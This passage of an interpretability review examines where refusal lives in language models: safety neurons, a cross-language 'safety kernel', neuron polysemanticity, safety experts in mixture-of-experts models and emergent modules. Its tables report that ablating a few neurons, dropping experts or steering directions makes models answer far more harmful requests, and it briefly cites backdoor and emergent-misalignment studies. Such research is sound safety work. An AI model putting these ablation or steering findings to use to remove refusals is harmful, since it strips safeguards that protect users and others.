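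For this kind of work, a signal that reliably reveals or changes a behaviour can be enough, even if it doesn't mark where the model normally produces that behaviour. Other researchers still study complete mechanisms, some of them without a learned replacement. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) and Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) argued for going back to the model's own neurons.

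## Safety neurons and the dispute over what a single neuron does

The researchers who traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku used learned features because single MLP neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Other teams kept working with neurons, and three studies from 2026 report that a set of at most 0.3% of them strongly affects whether a model refuses. In the same year, several researchers argued that single neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. If they are right, it may be possible to say what each neuron does. The neurons involved in refusing might still not form a separate group, because a neuron with a clear function can contribute to many behaviours.

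### One neuron in a thousand

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, applied difference in means, the method behind the refusal direction, to individual MLP neurons. They ran each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token. For neuron j in layer ℓ, they computed

δ(j, ℓ) = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

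They kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest difference in either direction, leaving out those that are highly active on almost any text. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is about 460 of 459,000 neurons. They then set these neurons to zero and counted how many of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench the model refused.

| Model size | Llama, refusals before → after | Qwen 2.5, refusals before → after |
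|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 billion | 90% → 34% | 93% → 12% |
| 3 billion | 84% → 47% | 90% → 58% |
| 7 to 8 billion | 90% → 34% | 87% → 2% |
| 70 to 72 billion | 86% → 18% | 78% → 8% |

Refusals fell by more than half in six of the eight models, while average accuracy on general knowledge questions changed by no more than one point. But Herring and colleagues counted refusals by keyword. They also had a judge model score each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, and these scores rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models, although the Llama models' refusal rate had fallen by 54 percentage points. Many of the Llama models' answers presumably no longer contained a refusal phrase but still gave little harmful help.

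The neurons' position may explain this. In the two models the researchers examined layer by layer, the chosen neurons were concentrated in the last tenth of the layers, just before the model chooses its next word. Some may produce the wording of a refusal but have little to do with the decision to refuse.

The selected neurons may also depend on the prompts used to find them. In another set of runs, Herring and colleagues searched with fewer prompts, and ablating the neurons they found left Llama-3.1-8B refusing 5% of requests, compared with 34% in the table. But the unmodified models also behaved differently in these runs. Llama-3.2-1B refused only 43% of harmful requests before any ablation, rather than 90%. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller set of search prompts, but those prompts cannot affect an unmodified model. Something else must have changed between the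 runs, so they are hard to compare.

The main experiments cover only Llama and Qwen models, and they compare the method with steering in the residual stream but not with ablating random neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project that took about 20 hours, tried a different way of steering neurons in Gemma-2-2B-it. It shifted the scores of the next words but did not overcome the model's refusals. Only replacing the residual stream across all layers and prompt positions overcame them, which suggests that refusal in this model does not depend on a few neurons.

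### Neurons shared across languages

Models tend to refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data than in English. Two teams that share two members asked whether refusals in different languages use the same neurons.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, define a neuron as a row or column of an attention matrix. They switched off each neuron, measured how much the model's output changed, and selected the top 3% for harmful prompts in each language. They then removed the neurons that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts, which eliminated more than 90% of the selection and left fewer than 0.3% of all neurons. As with SafeNeuron, most of the neurons that mattered for harmful text also mattered for harmless text. Next, they identified which of each language's remaining neurons were also on the English list.

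Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, searched the feed-forward blocks, where they define a neuron as one output of a weight matrix. Their score is

score = z(Δ/ρ) + z(Δ)

Here Δ is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones, ρ is the neuron's typical variation within each group, and z puts the values for one matrix on a common scale. A neuron scores high if it responds much more strongly to unsafe prompts and does so consistently. The researchers took the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons for each of six languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. Roughly 1,050 neurons in Qwen3-8B and 1,360 in Llama-3.1-8B appeared on all six lists; chance alone would produce almost none. The researchers call this shared set the safety kernel.

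Both teams set the outputs of their chosen neurons to zero, which they call masking, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. These are the results on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts:

| Neurons masked | Model | Before | After | Random neurons masked instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, found within one language | Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 52.4% | 22.5% |
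| Attention, found within one language | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 67.5% | 34.3% |
| Attention, shared with English | Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 34.0% | 23.1% |
| Attention, shared with English | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 40.7% | 36.5% |
| Feed-forward, shared by six languages | Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 69.1% | 17.6% |
| Feed-forward, shared by six languages | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | 71.6% | 24.2% |

The rates before masking differ partly because the rows cover different languages. Masking random neurons changed the rate by less than 3 points in every case. As with Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons, this comparison shows that the choice of neurons matters, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to safety.

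The evidence that languages share safety neurons is much stronger for the feed-forward set. Masking the kernel had about 90% of the effect of masking all 5,000 neurons for each language. In the table from Zhang and colleagues, the rise is 6 to 12 points for the shared neurons and 33 to 36 for the complete sets, although they call the two effects comparable. The shared neurons may still have a large effect per neuron, since there are fewer of them.

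The two studies also found their neurons in different parts of the same two models. If masking either set weakens refusal, neither can be the only set that refusal depends on. Xie and colleagues compared several ways of making Llama-3.1-8B safer and tested them on MultiJail in four languages. Training only the English attention neurons lowered the average attack success rate from 29.4% to 4.4%, as did training only the kernel. A method not restricted to selected neurons lowered it to 5.1%. Good results from training a set of neurons are therefore weak evidence that safety is located there.

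### Safety features and the language of the answer

Neurons shared across languages could still affect more than safety. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (August 2026) reported in *When Safety Speaks a Language* that safety-related features can also influence which language a model writes in. They used sparse autoencoders to study Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages. For each layer and language, they selected the five features whose activity best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the prompt's language.

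Each feature adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. To measure how closely the safety and language features were connected, the researchers matched each safety feature with the language feature whose direction was most similar, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. If three safety features had best matches of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the score would be 0.4. Two groups with no features in common can still have a high score if their features add similar directions to the stream.

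In Llama and Qwen, the connection was strongest in the late layers, where the safety features were also most informative. In Gemma, safety and language stayed largely separate at every depth. The score helped predict the side effects of an intervention. Changing safety features sometimes made the answers less fluent or switched them partly to another language, and in one case it changed the output language completely.

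The method may partly explain the difference between models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own autoencoders for Llama and Qwen but used published ones for Gemma, and different autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features. Five features per group also cover only a small part of what each layer represents.

Their results are compatible with the safety kernel. Requiring a neuron to appear on six language lists excludes neurons that are important in only some of those languages, but can still admit neurons that help control the output language as well as refusal. An attack success rate would not reveal that second role. English shared the least with the other languages in the geometry of its safety features, even though most safety training is thought to transfer from it. This finding is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' use of English as the reference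 point.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A well-known example, from an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are different. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with more concepts to represent than neurons represents each concept as a direction across several neurons, and fits in the extra concepts by using directions that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in September 2022, studies how this can arise in small networks.

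A small invented example shows how superposition would mislead someone mapping a network neuron by neuron. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

threats = (1, 0), recipes = (−0.5, 0.87), football = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer detects each concept by multiplying the neurons' values by that concept's vector, adding the results and setting negative totals to zero. When a text is about threats, the total is 1 for threats and −0.5 for each of the other concepts, which become zero. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If a text contained both threats and recipes, each would register at only half strength.

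| Subject of the text | Both neurons working | Neuron 1 removed | Neuron 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | threats 1 | nothing | threats 1 |
| Recipes | recipes 1 | recipes 0.75 | recipes 0.25, football 0.25 |
| Football | football 1 | football 0.75 | recipes 0.25, football 0.25 |

Removing neuron 1 makes threats undetectable but only weakens the representations of recipes and football. A researcher might reasonably call neuron 1 a safety neuron, although it helps to represent all three concepts. Removing neuron 2 makes recipes and football indistinguishable, but a researcher who tested only for threats would not discover this.

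Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo this kind of mixing. An autoencoder for the example would have three features, one per concept, and only one would be active on most texts. In real models, the features introduce problems of their own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that they reproduce the model's activations imperfectly, that one concept can split into several features or disappear into another, and that following a model through training requires extra computation. (This is a different study from the *Matryoshka attribution* paper, which also has a first author named Arora.)

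The connections between features would not be easy to interpret even if the features were perfect. Researchers had already found strong connections in Haiku between features that are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that such connections can arise because features communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features.

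### The case for returning to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues tested whether circuits made of neurons really need more parts than circuits made of autoencoder features. They used subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". The score m is the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong verb. After choosing a set of neurons from 300 pairs of sentences, they replaced all the other neurons' activations with their averages and measured

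faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the intact model − m with nothing working)

They also computed the same fraction for the rest of the model with the circuit removed, which they call completeness. A good circuit scores close to 1 on faithfulness and close to 0 on completeness. Suppose the intact model favours the right verb by 6 logits and a fully averaged model favours it by 0. If the circuit alone favours it by 5.7 logits and the rest of the model by 0.3, the circuit would score 0.95 on faithfulness and 0.05 on completeness.

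In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly and were about as small as circuits built from features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they often used the output of the whole MLP, where the contributions of many neurons have already been added together. Using the neurons' own activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap.

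The test shows that neurons can describe a circuit efficiently. Arora, Wu and colleagues also repeated an experiment previously done on Haiku and found neurons for the intermediate steps in naming a state's capital. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task that ends in one word. A refusal can depend on the meaning of a whole request, so it might require a much larger circuit.

Cammarata made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). A modern MLP neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project he took part in had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

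Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem polysemantic first responded to one concept and then began responding to neighbouring ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training would see two triggers that seem unrelated. He also argues that the best-known examples of superposition in image models had other causes, such as architectural problems that newer models have largely fixed.

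Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a compatible view from theory. She expects models to compress many features into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, researchers may have correctly expected superposition but looked for it in the wrong part of the model.

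Shone and Dunlap, in work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied what neurons add to the residual stream rather than which texts activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

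This result is evidence against the kind of mixing in the example above, where neuron 1 is involved in three subjects. But it depends on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read a neuron's output. The lens estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's output. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of the text positions used to compute the lens add noise, and described an improved version. An unclear readout could hide a second concept or suggest one that is not there.

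### How the percentages depend on the test

Whether a neuron has one function depends on how that is defined. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use, including whether a neuron responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description covers it, and whether it plays one causal role. A neuron can meet some of these criteria and not others. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to unrelated subjects but arguably plays a single causal role.

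Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% figure depends on what he counts as one thing and on how many weak activations he includes. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these samples as relatively small. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models are readable. Other researchers can check the result because Qwen3-32B is an open model.

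Goodfire's technical follow-up by Tigges and colleagues studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's predictions depended mostly on the strongest activations, and removing the weakest 92.2% in the parts they tested raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions of neurons and asked a judge model to use them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was 95% accurate, but it only had to distinguish these passages from random text, which is fairly easy. In a harder test, a model simulated a neuron's strong activations from the description alone. After the neuron was ablated, using the simulated values repaired 73% as much damage as the best possible repair of this kind. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

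The most detailed reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a clear description, nobody could read all the descriptions to explain one token.

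The reply also found that Goodfire's figure is lower because it leaves out a block of neurons that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that block, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. The group has not yet tested the estimate that 90% of poles have one job, but plans to do so.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions Goodfire's choice of texts and asks for tests on malicious prompts, system prompts, nonsense and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Malicious prompts matter most for refusal, because a description based on ordinary text may be accurate almost all the time and still fail on the requests a safety neuron is supposed to detect.

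### Readable neurons without a safety group

Shone and Dunlap's results on facts show why readable neurons do not have to form a separate group. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread across the network in parts that people could understand. Refusal could work similarly, with neurons for weapons, requests for instructions and the opening words of a refusal all contributing to the same answer. Each of these neurons might also be active in harmless conversations.

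Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied the effect of fine-tuning on such neurons by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Each fine-tuned model had learned one of three planted behaviours: a backdoor, which responds to a hidden trigger; emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour; or subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data with no apparent connection to it. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already learned in pretraining.

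If refusal training works the same way, the neurons involved in refusing would keep at least some of their earlier functions. Freezing them could then interfere with other learning, and ablating them could damage other abilities. But this is an inference, because the case study covers planted behaviours, not ordinary safety training.

Herring and colleagues provide more direct evidence by running the same search on the base versions of their eight models. They again found neurons in the late layers that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. In their examples, changing these neurons altered the content of a base model's answer without making it refuse. They conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing ability to distinguish the prompts into a mechanism for refusing.

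The comparison shows that similar neurons exist in similar layers, but not that the same neurons acquired a new role. The effect also appears in at least one base model. Ablation lowered refusals in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B from 35.4% to 21.2%. That relative drop of 40% is larger than the 36% drop in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after assistant training. Most of the other base models refused too rarely for a reduction to be informative.

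Neurons can be useful for safety even if they also have other functions. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering behaviour with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. But a developer who wants to protect refusal by freezing a few neurons needs to know what else those neurons do and whether others could replace them.

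## Refusal in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If refusal depended mainly on certain experts, developers could monitor or protect parts already built into the model, rather than safety neurons that researchers group together after training. Several studies have reported such "safety experts", but whether an expert qualifies can depend on how researchers count its use.

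### How the router selects experts

The router is a matrix W with one row per expert. It multiplies W by the token's vector x to give every expert a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights, which is called top-k selection, and adds up their outputs:

p = softmax(Wx)
output = Σ pₑ · FFNₑ(x), over the k selected experts

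FFNₑ(x) is the output of expert e, and pₑ is its weight. Some models rescale the selected weights, and some also have shared experts that process every token. Attention heads process every token, as in an ordinary model.

In June 2026, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied refusal in three open models of this kind:

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
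|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 20.3 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |

### First choices and full selections

In *SAFEx*, an early paper on safety experts, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) reported that switching off 12 of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen3 model lowered its refusal rate by 22%. They distinguished experts that detect harm from experts that control the response.

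The usual way to find candidates is to compare how often the router selects an expert on harmful and on harmless prompts. Marbut and colleagues did this for the last five tokens of 200 prompts of each kind. They counted an expert only when it was the router's first choice:

difference for e = share of harmful-prompt tokens with e first − share of harmless-prompt tokens with e first

Suppose a router selects four experts per token, and a researcher records how it ranks one expert on 100 tokens of each kind.

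| Rank of the expert | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 25 |
| Third | 10 | 30 |
| Fourth | 5 | 23 |
| Selected at any rank | 90 | 88 |

Counting only first choices gives a difference of 0.50, which makes this look like a safety expert, but counting all selections gives a difference of only 0.02. The ranking also matters little to the output, because in GPT-OSS the first expert has on average only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. With weights like these, the expert in the example would account for about 23% of the selected experts' total weight on harmful prompts and 22% on harmless ones. A ratio of 1.1 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.1 between the first and fourth experts' scores, so a small change in the token's vector could move an expert from fourth place to first.

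In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, a few experts showed large differences in how often they were the first choice, while most were neutral. The differences were more spread out in Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues measured the concentration by entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference. When they counted all selected experts rather than only first choices, entropy rose by 38% in GPT-OSS and about 44% in OLMoE, averaged over three system prompts, and hardly changed in Mixtral. They conclude that the apparent concentration in GPT-OSS largely disappears.

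Counting four or eight experts per token spreads the counts more widely, which may explain part of this rise. Comparing two random groups of harmless prompts would show how large this effect is. GPT-OSS still had much lower entropy than Mixtral (2.0 compared with 3.2) despite having more experts, so some concentration remained.

Lower-ranked experts can affect refusal too. Companies sometimes run fewer experts per token to make a model faster. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on nine models in *SafeStart*, using prompts that discouraged refusal. Dropping about a third of the selected experts made three models answer significantly more harmful requests. The increase was 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while general knowledge scores fell by less than two points. GPT-OSS showed no significant change. None of the three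 models rescales the remaining weights, so dropping experts also shrinks the combined output, which may explain part of the effect.

### Steering with one expert at a time

Marbut and colleagues also tested whether safety experts are a good source of steering directions. They forced the router to select each expert in turn and computed the difference between its average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. They subtracted this direction from the feed-forward output of the expert's layer. As a control, they used randomly chosen experts that the router ranked first at more similar rates on the two kinds of prompt.

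The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model answered after steering, first with directions from safety experts and then with directions from random experts.

| Model | No system prompt | Short safety prompt | Longer safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32% / 12% | 20% / 10% | 19% / 13% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% / 23% | 4% / 21% | 6% / 13% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 27% / 28% | 33% / 27% | 41% / 41% |

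Safety experts gave significantly better directions only in GPT-OSS. In Mixtral, they did worse than random experts under both safety prompts. The OLMoE results are less informative because the model refused only about half of the harmful requests before steering. Across all experts, the correlation between the difference in routing and the effect of steering was weak and changed sign between settings (−0.35 to 0.32).

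Directions taken from the whole residual stream led the models to answer 66 to 94% of harmful requests. A direction from a single safety expert achieved 78% of that effect on average, or 54% when the expert had to be in the same layer as the residual-stream direction. Some of the difference between these two figures may exist only because the unrestricted search covered more layers and token positions.

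At that fixed layer, directions from experts also lost much of their effect when the system prompt contained safety instructions. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries more of the refusal signal in that case, because attention heads bring in information from the system prompt, but they have not tested this by isolating attention.

Even the successful directions are weak evidence that refusal is located in the experts they came from. Forcing the router's choice made experts process tokens they would normally never receive. Later layers can also respond to a direction wherever it came from, as with Wang and Veitch's edits at random attention heads.

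### Routing by subject

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in subject as well as in harm, so a difference in routing may reflect the subject. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RARE* by giving models prewritten answers to harmful requests, some refusing and some complying. In GPT-OSS, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request shared an average of 7.9 of the eight most used experts in each layer, while refusals of two different requests shared 5.3. The gap was similar in DeepSeek-V2 (7.8 and 5.8) but small in Qwen3 (7.2 and 6.7).

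Routing differed less than half as much between a harmful request and a harmless rewrite with a similar topic and sentence structure as between two random harmful requests. A model can therefore refuse one request and comply with another while using nearly the same experts. The difference must then come from what those experts compute or from other parts of the model.

A smaller study of Mixtral is consistent with these findings. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) classified 216 of the model's 256 experts as shared between harmful and harmless prompts. It used only ten prompts of each kind and a threshold chosen by inspection, so the exact number means little.

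The experts a model activates while reading a prompt may also be a poor guide to those it activates while answering. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave GPT-OSS a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the late layers, both texts activated nearly identical experts while the model read them, but the patterns diverged once it began to answer the question. Counting expert activations over the last tokens of a prompt could therefore miss experts that matter only while the model writes a refusal.

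In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) found that, in five models, how often an expert was selected was a poor guide to whether it affected refusal.

### Harm detectors that refusal needs

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) looked for smaller units in GPT-OSS 20B, using transcoders like those Anthropic's researchers used to trace refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transcoders revealed features, which COAI calls "gate" neurons, that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated all refusals, but activating them on harmless prompts, even very strongly, did not make the model refuse.

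The features were therefore necessary for refusal but not sufficient. Refusal may require a second signal that harmless prompts do not produce, or the features may have too little effect on their own when the rest of the model's activity indicates an ordinary request. Removing other features that are equally active on harmful prompts would show whether refusal depends on harm detection in particular or fails after any comparable disruption.

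The same study found that a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, while the model's refusal became fixed only around layer 20. Steering along a single direction was most effective in layers 12 to 17, where it could both suppress and cause refusals. The harm-detecting features were not enough to produce a refusal on their own, so this direction probably represents a later step in the process.

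### The same harm signal in six languages

Kompella and Mahajan's *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (August 2026) investigated where in a model detecting harm stops leading to refusal, when the model refuses less reliably in some languages than in others. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Each of its 18 mixture-of-experts layers has 128 routed experts, and the router selects six per token. They used 100 harmful prompts with matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

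The model detected harm in much the same way in every language. At layer 11, the harm direction for English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those for the Indian languages. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 during every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

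The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction and was largest in the last layers. In a gradient-based estimate, the last layer's expert block pushed most strongly towards refusal, while attention in that layer pushed against refusal almost as strongly. Much of the expert block's contribution came from its shared expert, which a search limited to routing frequencies could not have found because the shared expert processes every token regardless of which experts the router selects.

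For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan then listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. The overlap between the English list and the lists for the Indian languages, measured by intersection over union, averaged 0.43 at layer 11 but 0.03 at layer 18, about what chance would produce. They suggest that the model detects harm with shared experts but turns that signal into a refusal with different experts in each language, which could explain the uneven refusals.

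A low overlap could also mean that routing at layer 18 has little to do with harm, since a list of the ten highest correlations always contains ten experts, even if all the correlations are noise. Repeating the search with new prompts in the same language would distinguish the two explanations, because only genuine language-specific experts should reappear. A check on Qwen3-30B-A3B found the same fall in overlap, but the model used did not write out its reasoning, so the check could not test how refusal develops during reasoning.

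### What designers decide and what training decides

Developers choose how many experts a layer has, how large they are and how many the router selects, but training determines what each expert does. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to keep a few experts from processing most of the text. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, this penalty encourages the router to spread each subject over many experts, which makes experts less likely to specialize by subject.

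In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how varied an expert's work is in GPT-OSS 20B and OLMoE. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted its selection and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert that handled only one subject would have all its features in one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. In the deepest layers tested, an expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in GPT-OSS and 10.8 in OLMoE. For example, one expert responded both to "spices and herbs" and to instructions in the C programming language.

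With 50 groups, a broad subject such as medicine could cover several of them, so these averages may overstate the variety, but they are still far from one subject per expert. Lasy and colleagues therefore read the earlier findings on refusal as evidence that certain experts participate in it, not that they do nothing else.

Developers can train a model so that an expert has a particular function. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), for example, moves hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can later remove.

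## Modules that form in training and modules that are imposed

Neurons may form groups that specialize in one function, even in a model that isn't a mixture of experts. Developers can also train a model so that a chosen capability concentrates in a part they can later remove. Researchers have reported both kinds of module for certain skills and bodies of knowledge. They have rarely looked for a refusal module in these ways, although one recent method comes close by isolating a tendency to cheat.

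### Neurons for four kinds of task

The human brain has largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the same division in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks, each made up of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and therefore have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every MLP neuron, they computed

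score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the right answer's lead over the alternative answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on the other, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the lead, its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron that reacts to the changed detail but doesn't affect the answer scores zero. The score approximates the result of an activation interchange without a separate run for each neuron.

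For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They measured the overlap between tasks as intersection over union. They also tested the neurons causally by interchanging the activations of one task's neurons while the model worked on another task.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost in other domains |
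|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

The averages in the last row mostly reflect formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. Many of those pairs are closely related tasks, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. The overlap was also clearly larger within each of the other domains, but the causal difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

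Similar wording does not fully explain the pattern. Clustering the tasks by neuron overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering them by prompt similarity scored 0.39 at best. In GPT-2, which fails at nearly all the reasoning tasks, the tasks showed little grouping apart from language.

However, the groups have no sharp boundary. The 3.0% overlap between domains is small, but it is about 60 times what two random selections would share. When the researchers selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. In Qwen2.5-32B, interchanging this larger set lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in the others.

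The interchange also makes the neurons look more necessary than they are, because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the top 0.1% of neurons to zero lowered accuracy on related formal tasks by only 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 for the interchange. On social reasoning, zeroing them lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and the interchange lowered it by 5.6. These neurons are fairly specific to their domain, but the model can mostly do the tasks without them.

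### Larger components and forced divisions

An earlier study found much less benefit in treating such groups as units. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) pruned three versions of Llama using many datasets to see which components each dataset depended on. They linked the datasets to cognitive skills and grouped components that served similar skills into communities. Each community had its own mixture of skills, but the skills did not group by broad categories such as memory or language.

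They then fine-tuned the models on data for particular skills. Training only the matching community changed the weights more than training a random set of equally many components, but it did not clearly improve accuracy. Training all the components worked best.

This is weak evidence against specialized neurons. Fine-tuning can make a skill use components that did not previously serve it, much as optimized edits at random attention heads made Alpaca more truthful. Han and colleagues also found that the neurons for all three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. A large component in those layers could easily contain neurons from several domains, so a division between neurons might not show up between components.

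In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find modules in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm grouped neurons and texts together, so that each module consisted of some neurons and the texts on which they were most active. It maximized the average activity of neurons on their own module's texts, multiplied by a balance score that penalizes very small modules. The resulting modules corresponded to subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. When the researchers set the number of modules to 20 instead of 10, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing.

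The modules contain information about the texts. In the largest model, the average activity of 15 modules could be used to identify a text's category 82% of the time, compared with 79% for groups from a standard clustering method. But the modules are separate because the algorithm has to assign every neuron to exactly one of them, even if the neuron is active in several. Researchers also choose the number of modules. Yu and colleagues did not ablate the modules, so their results don't show that the model can perform one function without the neurons assigned to another.

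### Why a rule may differ from a topic

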